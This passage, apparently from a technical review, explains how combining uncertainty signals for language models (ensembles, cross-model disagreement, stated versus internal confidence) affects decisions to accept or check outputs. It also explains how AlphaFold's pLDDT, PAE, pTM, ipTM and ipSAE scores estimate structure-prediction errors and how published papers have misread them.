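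Whether avoiding errors justifies withholding some right answers depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a withheld one counts as zero. On trivia, answering everything gives 304 − 196c points, and using the threshold gives 230 − 34c. The threshold does better than answering everything if c is above 74/162, or about 0.46, and better than answering nothing if c is below 230/34, or about 6.8. If c is 10, the 34 remaining errors outweigh the 230 right answers, and the user needs a stricter threshold or a better confidence score.

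For yes-or-no questions, the threshold beats answering everything only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2.7 points, because it withholds so many right answers. These limits are uncertain. The observed error rate on the 264 accepted trivia answers was 13%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 17%. The researchers also rescaled the scores using the same questions on which they tested the threshold. A company using such a filter would have to set the scale and the threshold in advance, on labelled questions like those its users ask, and check them again when the questions change.

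## What several uncertainty signals add to one

The filter in the last example used a score that already combined two signals, sequence probability and agreement among samples. Adding a second signal can help rank right outputs above wrong ones more accurately. It can also indicate why an output is uncertain, so the user can choose a suitable response.

### Two numbers from one ensemble

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, called members, that are trained separately and usually start from different random weights. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble by running a single network repeatedly, with different random parts switched off each time, and treating each run as a member.

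Both methods show how much the members differ, as well as their average. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares two extreme cases to a group of doctors. The doctors may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may make confident diagnoses that contradict each other. With two possible diagnoses, the average can be 50/50 in both cases, so a confidence score based on the average cannot distinguish the two.

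Entropy can. For two labels, a probability p has an entropy of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. If M members give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) · Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions plus the members' disagreement. The disagreement is the average KL divergence, in bits, between each member's prediction and the averaged prediction. It is zero only if all members give the same probability. Many researchers use the average entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

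| Probabilities from four members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Disagreement (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average is 0.5 in every row. If the members in the top row are right, both labels are equally likely and more training data would not help to predict which one occurs. In the bottom row, more data should show which pair of members is right.

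A disagreement of 0.92 bits depends on how the developers built the ensemble as well as on the input. Heiss and colleagues point out that members differ more if each learns from a different random sample of the training data than if all learn from the whole set. The learning rate and other training settings also affect the disagreement, and developers usually choose them without considering that effect.

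### Conflicting definitions

Researchers also disagree about what the two terms mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that has ruled out every probability for a label except 0 and 1, which is the extreme case of the table's bottom row. Under the formula above, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many candidate models still fit the data, which puts it close to its minimum because only two are left. Under a definition based on distance from the training examples, it depends on where those examples lie.

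Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If an analyst fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some researchers count the resulting error as aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a curved model can.

The classification can even change during a conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. This uncertainty is irreducible for a system that has to answer immediately, but a system that can ask a follow-up question can remove it.

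### Whether the two estimates differ in practice

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi et al., 2024) found that aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rank inputs similarly, which they should not do if they measure different things. Kirchhof and colleagues report that the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999 for a wide range of methods, including ensembles. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, although this is supposed to be an epistemic task. The epistemic estimates also predicted noise in human labels about as well as the aleatoric ones.

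For example, suppose four members all give a familiar image a probability of 0.95. The average entropy is 0.29 bits and the disagreement is 0. For an unfamiliar image, they give 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The disagreement rises to 0.16 bits, but the average entropy also rises, to 0.81 bits, because the members are individually less certain. Both numbers can rise even when the image is not ambiguous, because a model that has learned little about a kind of input cannot reliably estimate how ambiguous such inputs are.

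Several newer methods get the two signals from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier that first estimates simple concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict the overall rating. Five small predictors estimate each concept, and the variance between their estimates is the epistemic signal. A separate predictor, trained on human annotations to estimate how often people disagree or can't tell, supplies the aleatoric signal.

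On restaurant reviews, the variance had a correlation of about 0.3 with the classifier's errors. The separate predictor had a correlation of up to 0.785 with how often annotators marked a concept as unknown, compared with 0.356 for the best other method. When the researchers removed this predictor, the correlation with unknown marks also fell to 0.356, while the correlation between variance and errors hardly changed. Increasing the number of concept predictors from 3 to 15 raised the correlation between variance and errors from 0.19 to 0.31 and left the correlation with unknown marks at about 0.78.

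The signals thus respond to different parts of the system, but much of the improvement comes from training on human disagreement, which few datasets record. Without disagreement labels, the best alternative reached 0.52. Results were also much weaker on a dataset with 28 emotions, where correlations were at most about 0.10 with errors and 0.20 with annotator disagreement.

*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) obtains two signals from one trained network without changing it, by adding a small module with two parts. One part predicts how noisy the output is, which gives the aleatoric signal. The other alters the network's internal features as much as possible while keeping the prediction as close as possible to the original, and any remaining change in the prediction is the epistemic signal. On one set of medical images, GLV2, the aleatoric signal detected errors better, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared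 with 0.77. On another, HAM10000, the epistemic signal was better, at 0.86 compared with 0.77. Gaps this large mean that the two signals rank the images differently. An analyst who kept only one could therefore easily choose the wrong one, although these results don't establish that the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit.

By definition, more training data should reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues tested this on six text-classification datasets by comparing ensembles trained on 10% of the data with ensembles trained on all of it. With 50 ensemble members, the epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six datasets, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic decrease. This is compatible with the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found, because the average levels of two estimates can respond differently to more data even if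 both rank individual inputs in nearly the same order.

### Using disagreement to correct the score

Heiss and colleagues also use disagreement to improve the ensemble's probabilities. Ordinary temperature scaling applies one number to the averaged prediction, so it cannot make the ensemble more confident about familiar inputs and less confident about unfamiliar ones. JUCAL, their method, fits two numbers on a calibration set. For each label, it changes the logit zₘ of member m to

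[z̄ + c₂(zₘ − z̄)] / c₁

where z̄ is the average logit for that label. The number c₁ works like a temperature, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between members. The method then converts the new logits to probabilities and averages them.

Suppose an ensemble with two members chooses between two labels. For one input, both members have log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. For a second input, their log-odds are 4 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.5, which average 0.74. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the first prediction stays at 0.88 because the members agree. For the second input, the log-odds become 6 and −2, which lowers the average probability to 0.56.

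On the text datasets, this correction reduced the log score by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% at the same coverage. Five members with the correction did better on most datasets than 50 members with a single temperature. The paper is labelled a preliminary version. Its main result is that a second signal can help even if the user never sees it, because the system can use it to produce a better single probability.

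### Errors that one model repeats

Agreement among samples misses errors that a model repeats, and an ordinary ensemble has a similar weakness, because all its members learn from similar data. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare a model's answers with those of models from other companies. They used five models with seven to nine billion parameters, made by Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and calculated three quantities:

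Own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers  
Total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the group  
Cross-model term = total uncertainty − own variation

Suppose a model always says that a bridge opened in 1930, while the other models give several different years. Its own variation is 0, but its total uncertainty is high. If the others had also answered 1930, both numbers would be low. Adding the cross-model term to the model's own variation gives the total, so the combined score measures how far the model's answers are from those of the group.

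The researchers pooled ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and mathematics, and looked at the 5% of cases where the first model's own answers varied least. Even in these cases, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods used other models only when the first model's answers varied, so they would have missed these errors.

With ten samples for each method, total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than own variation on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 in translation. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance.

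The gains look smaller in selective prediction. The table shows the accuracy of the accepted answers when the system rejects the most uncertain 20%.

| Task | Own variation | Cross-model term | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions requiring several facts (HotpotQA) | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| Translation (WMT16) | 97.2% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 54.2% |
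| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

On HotpotQA, the share of errors among accepted answers fell by about a tenth, from 33.8% to 30.8%. On trivia, the cross-model term alone did much worse than the model's own variation, but combining the two improved the result slightly. On misconceptions, the combination did worse at this threshold but had a lower average risk over the whole risk-coverage curve.

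Cross-model comparison works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ considerably, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model term predicted errors in summaries poorly. The comparison also fails if all the models have learned the same mistake, for example from overlapping training data. It needs no more samples than ordinary agreement, but it requires access to several models of similar ability.

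### Training one predictor on several scores

A developer who has several scores and some labelled answers can train a classifier to combine them. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) did this for three sizes of GPT-4.1. The classifier used the model's stated confidence and three scores that compare sampled answers, including semantic entropy. It also used whether the model had correctly answered the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set. The researchers tried logistic regression and random forests and reported the better result. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model.

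| Questions | Stated confidence alone | Best score from samples | Classifier without the sample scores | Classifier with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Search-engine questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| School science | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

The full classifier beat both kinds of single score in every row of this table, and in 11 of 12 cases across the three models. Its lead over the better single score in the table was modest, ranging from 0.013 to 0.059. Its more important advantage may be that it learned from labelled data which score to rely on, because no single score was best everywhere. Stated confidence was far better than the other kind of score on school science and far worse on obscure facts.

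Part of the improvement comes from the similar questions rather than from combining scores, and the table partly separates the two effects. On school science, adding the similar questions to stated confidence made no difference, but then adding the sample scores raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.911. On search-engine questions, both additions helped. The sample scores require 20 additional answers per question, so their small gain on school science may not justify the extra computation.

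The classifier was also well calibrated. On obscure facts, its ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.33 for stated confidence and 0.18 for stated confidence after temperature scaling. On the other three datasets, temperature-scaled stated confidence was calibrated about as well as the classifier or slightly better. The developer has to train a new classifier for each task, and the classifier needs reference questions similar to those users ask.

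### Stated confidence against internal probability

Two signals from the same model can also disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated with the probability they gave to their chosen option, on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. The correlation was 0.48 when each signal was first averaged for every combination of model, task and prompt. Settings with high internal confidence therefore tended to have high stated confidence too, but the two signals were only weakly related on individual answers.

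Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating a model's stated confidence separately from the probability it assigns to its answer, and tracking mismatches between the two. If the stated confidence is high but the probability is low, they suggest that the system flag the answer, abstain or draw more samples. They recommend this as a check within the system and do not propose showing users both numbers.

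Two signals can correlate weakly without both being informative. Prompts that praised or criticised the model, or contained irrelevant remarks, raised its stated confidence and weakened the correlation between that confidence and the model's internal probability. Kumaran found that stated confidence adds little to token probabilities as a predictor of correctness, so a mismatch between stated confidence and internal probability may be a useful warning mainly because the internal probability is low.

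A model's stated confidence can still add information to agreement among its sampled answers. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. The most common answer was right 73% of the time, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised this to 78%. The model was asked for its confidence only in the second case, so the different prompt may account for some of the gain.

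### When a single probability is enough

Suppose a user can only accept an output or ask an expert to check it. An accepted error costs 10 points. A check costs 3.5 and always finds the right answer. If p is the probability that the output is right, given all the signals, the expected costs are

Accept: 10(1 − p)  
Check: 3.5

Accepting is the better choice whenever p is above 0.65, and nothing else about the signals affects that choice. An output with p = 0.6 needs checking regardless of whether the question was vague or the model lacked information. More signals can make p more informative, but the system can combine them before it reports anything. Mbacke and colleagues argue similarly for reporting one calibrated probability, because it supports decisions directly.

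A single number can be enough even for a user who has independent evidence. Suppose p is 0.6, so the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the user remembers something that is three times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82, and the user should accept the answer. This works only if the user's evidence is independent of the signals behind the score, given whether the answer is right. The argument for a single number also assumes that the number is calibrated.

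### When the cause of the uncertainty matters

Separate signals become more useful when the user has more options. Suppose half of the outputs scored 0.6 answer vague questions, and the other half lack information that a document search could supply. Asking the user to clarify carries a penalty of 2 points, and so does a search. The action that addresses the cause raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 95%, while the other action leaves it unchanged. The table gives the expected penalty for each response, including the penalty for any remaining errors.

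| Response | Vague question | Missing information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask for clarification | 2.5 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Search documents | 6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Clarify and search | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask an expert | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A user who sees only the score of 0.6 should send every case to an expert, for a loss of 3.5 points per case. If another signal always identified the cause of the uncertainty, the user could clarify vague questions and search for missing information instead, which would reduce the loss to 2.5 points. The signal would not change the probability that the original answer is right.

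Real signals are sometimes wrong. If the signal identifies the cause correctly with probability q, following it costs

2.5q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 3.5q

This is less than 3.5 only if q is above about 71%. At 90% it is 2.85, but at 60% it is 3.9, so the user would do better to ignore the signal. Two estimates that almost always rise and fall together are therefore of little use here, even if each one detects errors well. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would achieve 50%. A signal that accurate would be worthless in this example. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to measure this before relying on such a signal.

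The useful categories depend on the available actions. In screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, Xu and Fan suggest taking a new picture if the image is blurred, and expert review or a better model if the disease pattern is unfamiliar. Mukherjee and colleagues assign an action to each combination of their two signals on restaurant reviews:

| Disagreement between predictors | Ambiguity of the text | Accuracy | Proposed action |
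|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% | Automate |
| High | Low | 56.6% | Collect more training data |
| Low | High | 85.7% | Send to a person |
| High | High | 65.3% | Abstain |

The classifier is right most often on the cases they would send to a person, so the ambiguity signal would misdirect checks if the only aim were to catch errors. They would involve a person because people may reasonably disagree about what such a review means. Collecting training data helps with future reviews but does not settle the current one.

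Separate signals can also help when the user knows something about one of them. Suppose a model's own samples suggest that its answer has a 90% chance of being right, but other models disagree, so the system reports a combined probability of 0.5. If the question concerns an event that happened after the other models' training ended, their disagreement means little. A user who knows this and sees both signals can go back to 0.9 and accept the answer, with an expected loss of 1 point instead of the 3.5 for asking an expert. A user who sees only the combined 0.5 cannot make this correction. The benefit depends on the user interpreting the signals correctly, which is an assumption in calculations of this kind.

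## AlphaFold's several confidence measures

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, gives several confidence measures with each prediction. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, according to *Fold or flop* (2026). Biologists use these structures to work out how a protein functions, look for places where a drug could bind and plan experiments. One part of a predicted structure can be almost exactly right while another is wrong, so the measures cover different parts and different kinds of error.

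### What each measure estimates

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. Many proteins have several domains, which are sections that each fold into a compact shape. Structural biologists measure distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring residues in a chain are about 4 Å apart.

The predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT) estimates each residue's local accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. It predicts the residue's LDDT score, which compares the residue's distances to its neighbours in the predicted and real structures. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains, LDDT averages the shares of these distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. For example, shares of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% give a score of 77.5. Only neighbours count, so a residue can score highly even if its whole domain is in the wrong place.

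The predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates the error in residues' positions relative to one another. The PAE for residues i and j is the expected distance, in ångströms, between the predicted and real positions of residue j when the two structures are lined up exactly at residue i. A protein with 200 residues has 200 pLDDT values but 40,000 PAE values, which the database displays as a square plot.

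The predicted template modelling score (pTM) condenses these errors into one number between 0 and 1 for the overall fold. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, gives a simplified formula:

pTM ≈ maxᵢ (1/L) · Σⱼ 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 · ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

Here L is the number of residues. A residue adds 1 to the sum if its expected error is zero and 0.5 if the error equals d₀, which is larger for longer proteins. The formula takes the highest result across all choices of residue i as the point of alignment.

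Proteins often work in complexes of several chains. The interface score, ipTM, estimates whether AlphaFold has placed the chains correctly relative to each other. It uses the same fraction, but aligns the structures on a residue in one chain and averages over the residues in the other chains.

### How the network learns to predict its own error

During training, the real structure is available, so the developers can calculate the errors in each prediction. A small additional network, or head, takes AlphaFold's internal representation of each residue as input and learns to predict that residue's LDDT. The head can then predict LDDT for a new protein without the real structure. This method resembles classifiers that use a language model's activations to predict whether its answer is right.

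A second head divides the possible error for each pair of residues into 64 ranges, each 0.5 Å wide, and gives each range a probability. The PAE is the average error under these probabilities. If the head gives a probability of 80% to an error of about 1.75 Å and 20% to one of about 20.25 Å, the PAE is 5.45 Å, even though an error of that size has almost no probability. AlphaFold therefore calculates pTM from all the probabilities instead of from the PAE. In Dunbrack's tests on pairs of chains, the two methods gave similar scores.

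AlphaFold 3 (2024) needed a different procedure for training its confidence scores. The model starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in many steps, but each training example covers only one step, so there is no finished structure to compare with the real one. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a "mini-rollout" that generates a whole structure during training in fewer, larger steps. The confidence head learns from the errors in that structure.

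### Two domains on a flexible link

Suppose two proteins each have two domains of 100 residues, joined by a link of 20 residues. In both proteins, the pLDDT is 92 throughout the domains and 40 in the link, and the PAE between the link and the domains is 15 Å. These values are the same even though only the second protein's domains have a fixed arrangement that AlphaFold can predict.

| Measure | Flexible link | Fixed arrangement |
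|---|---|---|
| Average pLDDT | 87 | 87 |
| PAE within each domain | 2 Å | 2 Å |
| PAE between the domains | 25 Å | 4 Å |
| pTM | 0.43 | 0.71 |

A biologist can trust the shape of each domain in the first protein, but not how the domains are arranged. The prediction could help find a drug-binding pocket inside one domain, but a predicted pocket between the two domains might not exist. This difference between the proteins does not show up in the average pLDDT. The pTM shows that something is wrong with the first protein but not what, since a protein with an expected error of 6.3 Å everywhere would also have a pTM of 0.43.

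*Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two proteins (database IDs P54725 and Q5VSL9). Both have domains with high pLDDT, but only Q5VSL9 has low PAE between its domains.

The measures show where a prediction is uncertain, but not why. EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, part of an online course by the European institute that hosts the database, gives two reasons for a score below 50. The region may be naturally disordered, with no fixed structure, or AlphaFold may lack the information to predict its structure. More data could help only in the second case. A high PAE between two domains is similarly ambiguous, because the domains may really move relative to each other.

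Disorder explains many of the low scores. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) used low pLDDT to identify disordered residues in a standard test, with an AUROC of 0.897. Another of AlphaFold's outputs, trained to predict whether experiments would reveal a residue's position, reached 0.921.

### How closely the measures match real errors

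*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) reports a test of AlphaFold 2 on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than any in its training data. The correlation between a chain's pLDDT and its real LDDT was 0.76. On average the two were very close, with a pLDDT of 90 corresponding to a real score of about 88.6. The correlation between pTM and the real score for the overall fold was 0.85. The scores are therefore reliable on average, but the prediction for an individual chain can be considerably better or worse than its score.

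*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with data from X-ray crystallography, which shows where the atoms in a crystal are. The table shows how far the residues' predicted positions were from their positions in the experimental structures. For comparison, the last row gives the differences between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

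| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors become more common as pLDDT falls. But 86% of the residues in the sample scored above 90, so this group contained about two thirds of all errors larger than 2 Å. Keeping only these residues would have lowered the share of residues with errors this large from about 13% to 10%.

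Some errors at high pLDDT are in how parts of the protein are positioned relative to each other, which pLDDT does not measure. Terwilliger and colleagues laid each whole prediction over the real structure, so even a perfectly folded domain counted as an error if it was in the wrong place. They then bent the predictions smoothly to fit the real structures while preserving local detail, which reduced the median difference per structure from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, the same as for pairs of crystal forms after the same treatment. Much of the error in the backbone, the protein's main chain, was therefore large-scale distortion or misplacement.

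Local errors remained in the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and often take part in binding. To exclude distortion, the researchers attached each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the experimental structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the crystal data. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystal forms were 6% and 2%. DeepMind had estimated that 7% of side chains would be clearly wrong at a pLDDT above 90 and 30% between 70 and 90. Those estimates imply about 10% for this sample, which roughly matches the 7% the researchers found.

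Errors were no less common in the residues biologists care about most. The publications describing the 102 structures in this analysis named 733 individual residues, and 53 of them (again 7%) had side chains incompatible with the data.

The sample was easier to predict than many of the proteins people use AlphaFold for. Only 2% of its residues had a pLDDT below 70, compared with 42% in AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. The error rates for the two lowest groups in the table are therefore less certain than the others.

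Confidence can also be high for a structure that a protein adopts only under certain conditions. EMBL-EBI's course gives the example of 4E-BP2, a protein that is disordered on its own but forms a helix when it binds to its partner. AlphaFold 2, whose training data included the bound structure, predicts the helix with high pLDDT even for the protein alone.

PAE can also be misleading. *AlphaFold Error Estimates* (Goddard, 2022), a guide to the viewing program ChimeraX, describes a prediction for DNA topoisomerase, an enzyme made of two identical chains. The PAE plot correctly showed uncertainty about how the chains fit together, but it suggested that each chain's shape was reliable, even though that shape differed from the crystal structure. ChimeraX can use PAE to group residues into apparently reliable units. The problem wasn't visible with the default grouping setting, but a stricter setting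 showed uncertainty within each chain.

### Why ipTM can be low for a correct complex

Biologists also use ipTM to judge whether two proteins bind at all. Dunbrack objects that ipTM averages over whole chains, including parts that have nothing to do with the binding. KRAS and a domain of RAF1, which bind to each other, have an ipTM of 0.9 when the user enters only the parts that fold. When Dunbrack added 120 disordered residues to each chain, AlphaFold predicted the same contact, but the ipTM fell to 0.59.

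The formula explains the drop. The disordered residues made up 41% of the longer KRAS chain. With the structures aligned on a RAF1 residue at the contact, the ordered part of KRAS scored about 0.9 and the disordered part about 0.2, so the average was

0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.61

which is close to the actual 0.59. Adding disorder only to RAF1 had no effect, because AlphaFold can still align on a RAF1 residue and average over a fully ordered KRAS chain.

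Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE, counts only pairs of residues whose PAE is below a cutoff, such as 10 or 15 Å, and calculates d₀ from the number of residues that pass instead of from the full length of both chains. For the KRAS example, ipSAE was 0.8.

The second change prevents a few expected errors that are low by chance from producing a high score. For example, RAF1 is not known to bind the protein RIPK1. The pair's ipTM was 0.29, and applying a 15 Å cutoff alone raised the score to 0.46. Because only 75 residues passed the cutoff, the second change reduced d₀ from 11.75 to 3.05 Å. With the smaller d₀, an expected error of 5 Å contributes 0.27 instead of 0.85, and the final ipSAE was 0.04.

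The next table gives scores for six protein pairs, using a cutoff of 10 Å. The first four pairs are known to bind, and in each, one partner attaches through a short segment.

| Pair | Prediction | ipTM | ipSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDM2 and p53 | Correct | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| SIAH1 and calcyclin-binding protein | Correct | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| KEAP1 and NF2L2 | Correct | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MAPK10 and SH3BP5 | Wrong segment in the binding site | 0.44 | 0.02 |
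| RAF1 and lysozyme | Not known to bind | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| RAF1 and RIPK1 | Not known to bind | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The correct prediction for MDM2 and p53 had a lower ipTM than the wrong one for MAPK10, so no ipTM threshold could separate the correct predictions from the rest. Any ipSAE threshold between 0.02 and 0.55 separates them.

Six pairs are too few to establish how well ipSAE works in general. Dunbrack also compared 40 pairs with known complexes to 70 random pairings of the same proteins. The ipTM values of the two groups overlapped between 0.3 and 0.7, and ipSAE separated them better. He cautions that ipSAE needs further tests, including whether it can rank several predictions for the same complex by accuracy. He also calls the formula's minimum d₀ for very short segments somewhat arbitrary.

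A better formula cannot correct errors in the PAE values themselves. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) notes that such recalculated scores use the same features as the originals. To show that accurate PAE values matter, it also calculates the scores from the real errors, which are known only when an experimental structure exists.

Some laboratories now use the old and new scores together. *AlphaFold‐driven discovery of oxysterol‐binding protein‐related protein‐phosphoinositide 3‐, 4‐, and 5‐phosphatase interactions* (2026) screened possible pairs with ipTM, ipSAE and a weighted sum of ipTM and pTM. Pairs needed a sum above 0.80 to count as high confidence but could remain in the screen at 0.40. A low threshold makes sense in a first search, where missing a real interaction may be worse than checking a false one.

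### One score for ranking, several for judging

Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3's confidence measures on complexes from a set of 8,856 structures published after its training data ended. Predictions with higher ipTM values tended to have more accurate contacts between proteins, and between proteins and other molecules. The researchers did not exclude complexes similar to the training data, so the measures may work less well for unfamiliar complexes.

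AlphaFold 3 can produce different structures for the same input, so it also needs a way to choose between them. AlphaFold Server, the web version, generates five predictions per job and displays the one with the highest ranking score. EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server* gives the formula:

Ranking score = 0.8 · ipTM + 0.2 · pTM + 0.5 · disorder − 100 · clash

"Disorder" is the share of the structure that is disordered, and "clash" is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. In the guide's sample output, ipTM and pTM are both 0.91 and disorder is 0.18, so the score is 0.91 + 0.09 = 1.00.

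The score includes a disorder term because AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts plausible structure in regions that have none. This term can rank a less confident prediction above a more confident one. A prediction with ipTM and pTM both at 0.80 and no disorder scores 0.80, while one with both at 0.72 and a fifth of its structure disordered scores 0.82. The score can reach 1.5, so it is not a probability, and EMBL-EBI tells users to rely on it only for ranking.

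Choosing one structure automatically requires ranking the predictions in a single order, but a biologist who wants to use part of that structure needs to know how reliable that part is. The best ranking also depends on the purpose. Abramson and colleagues ranked predictions by the ipTM of a pair of chains when they were interested in the contact between them, by a single chain's pTM for its shape, and by average pLDDT for a chemically modified residue.

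Ranking was especially useful for antibodies bound to their targets. As the researchers ran AlphaFold 3 with more random starting values, up to 1,000, the predictions they selected by ipTM kept getting better. The extra runs did not greatly improve predictions for other kinds of molecule.

The sample output also shows that an average can obscure large differences within one complex. The complex has four chains and an overall ipTM of 0.91. The fourth chain scores 0.83 and 0.84 with the first two chains but only 0.10 with the third, so its own average is 0.59. That average alone could suggest that the chain's position is doubtful relative to all three. A user who wants to know how the fourth chain attaches to the first would learn more from the score for that pair.

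### Official guidance and documented misreadings

EMBL-EBI's course advises users to read pLDDT and PAE together. At a pLDDT above 90, the backbone and side chains are usually accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues advise interpreting regions below 50 only as a sign of possible disorder. They also advise against interpreting the relative position of two domains if the PAE between them is consistently high.

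EMBL-EBI's *PAE* warns that ignoring this measure can lead to mistakes, and gives the example of mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1. The PAE indicates that the relative position of two of the protein's domains is essentially random. But the domains appear close together in the predicted structure, which a viewer could take as evidence that they interact.

Several published papers describe or use the measures in questionable ways. These cases do not come from controlled experiments, so they cannot show how common such mistakes are or whether offering several measures prevents more errors than it causes.

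*Development of GFP-expressing infectious clones for PRRSV using TAR cloning* (2025), a virology paper, gives the range of pTM as 0 to 100, but it is 0 to 1. It also colours high-confidence regions red and low-confidence ones blue. The AlphaFold database uses blue for high confidence and orange for very low confidence, so a reader used to the database could easily misread the figure.

The file format creates a similar risk. AlphaFold stores pLDDT in the field that experimental structures use for the B-factor, where a higher number means that an atom's position is less certain. A person or program that reads pLDDT as a B-factor would mistake the most reliable regions for the least reliable. According to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the two major crystallography software packages now convert pLDDT into an estimated B-factor.

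Another mistake is to treat confidence as a property of the proteins. *Strategies for Survival of Staphylococcus aureus in Host Cells* (2025) calls an interaction "stronger" if its ipTM and pTM add up to at least 0.75. Both scores estimate the accuracy of the predicted structure, not how tightly the two proteins bind. As written, the rule is also lenient, because two scores of 0.4 would pass. The paper acknowledges that some of its predictions are wrong and that experiments remain the standard.

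*iORandLigandDB* (2023) presents predicted structures for 4,426 odorant receptors, the proteins with which insects detect smells, and grades each by its average pLDDT. Most scored above 80, which the paper treats as good enough for further research. The database also predicts how odour molecules fit into the receptors, which depends on the few residues around the binding site. Those residues can score low even when the average is high. For example, a 400-residue receptor would still average 85 if the 20 residues around its binding site had a pLDDT of 60 and the rest averaged 86.3.

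## What people do with a single score, phrase or set

Experiments give more general evidence than individual cases like the misread AlphaFold scores, because researchers can show different people the same AI outputs, with or without a confidence score, and compare their decisions.

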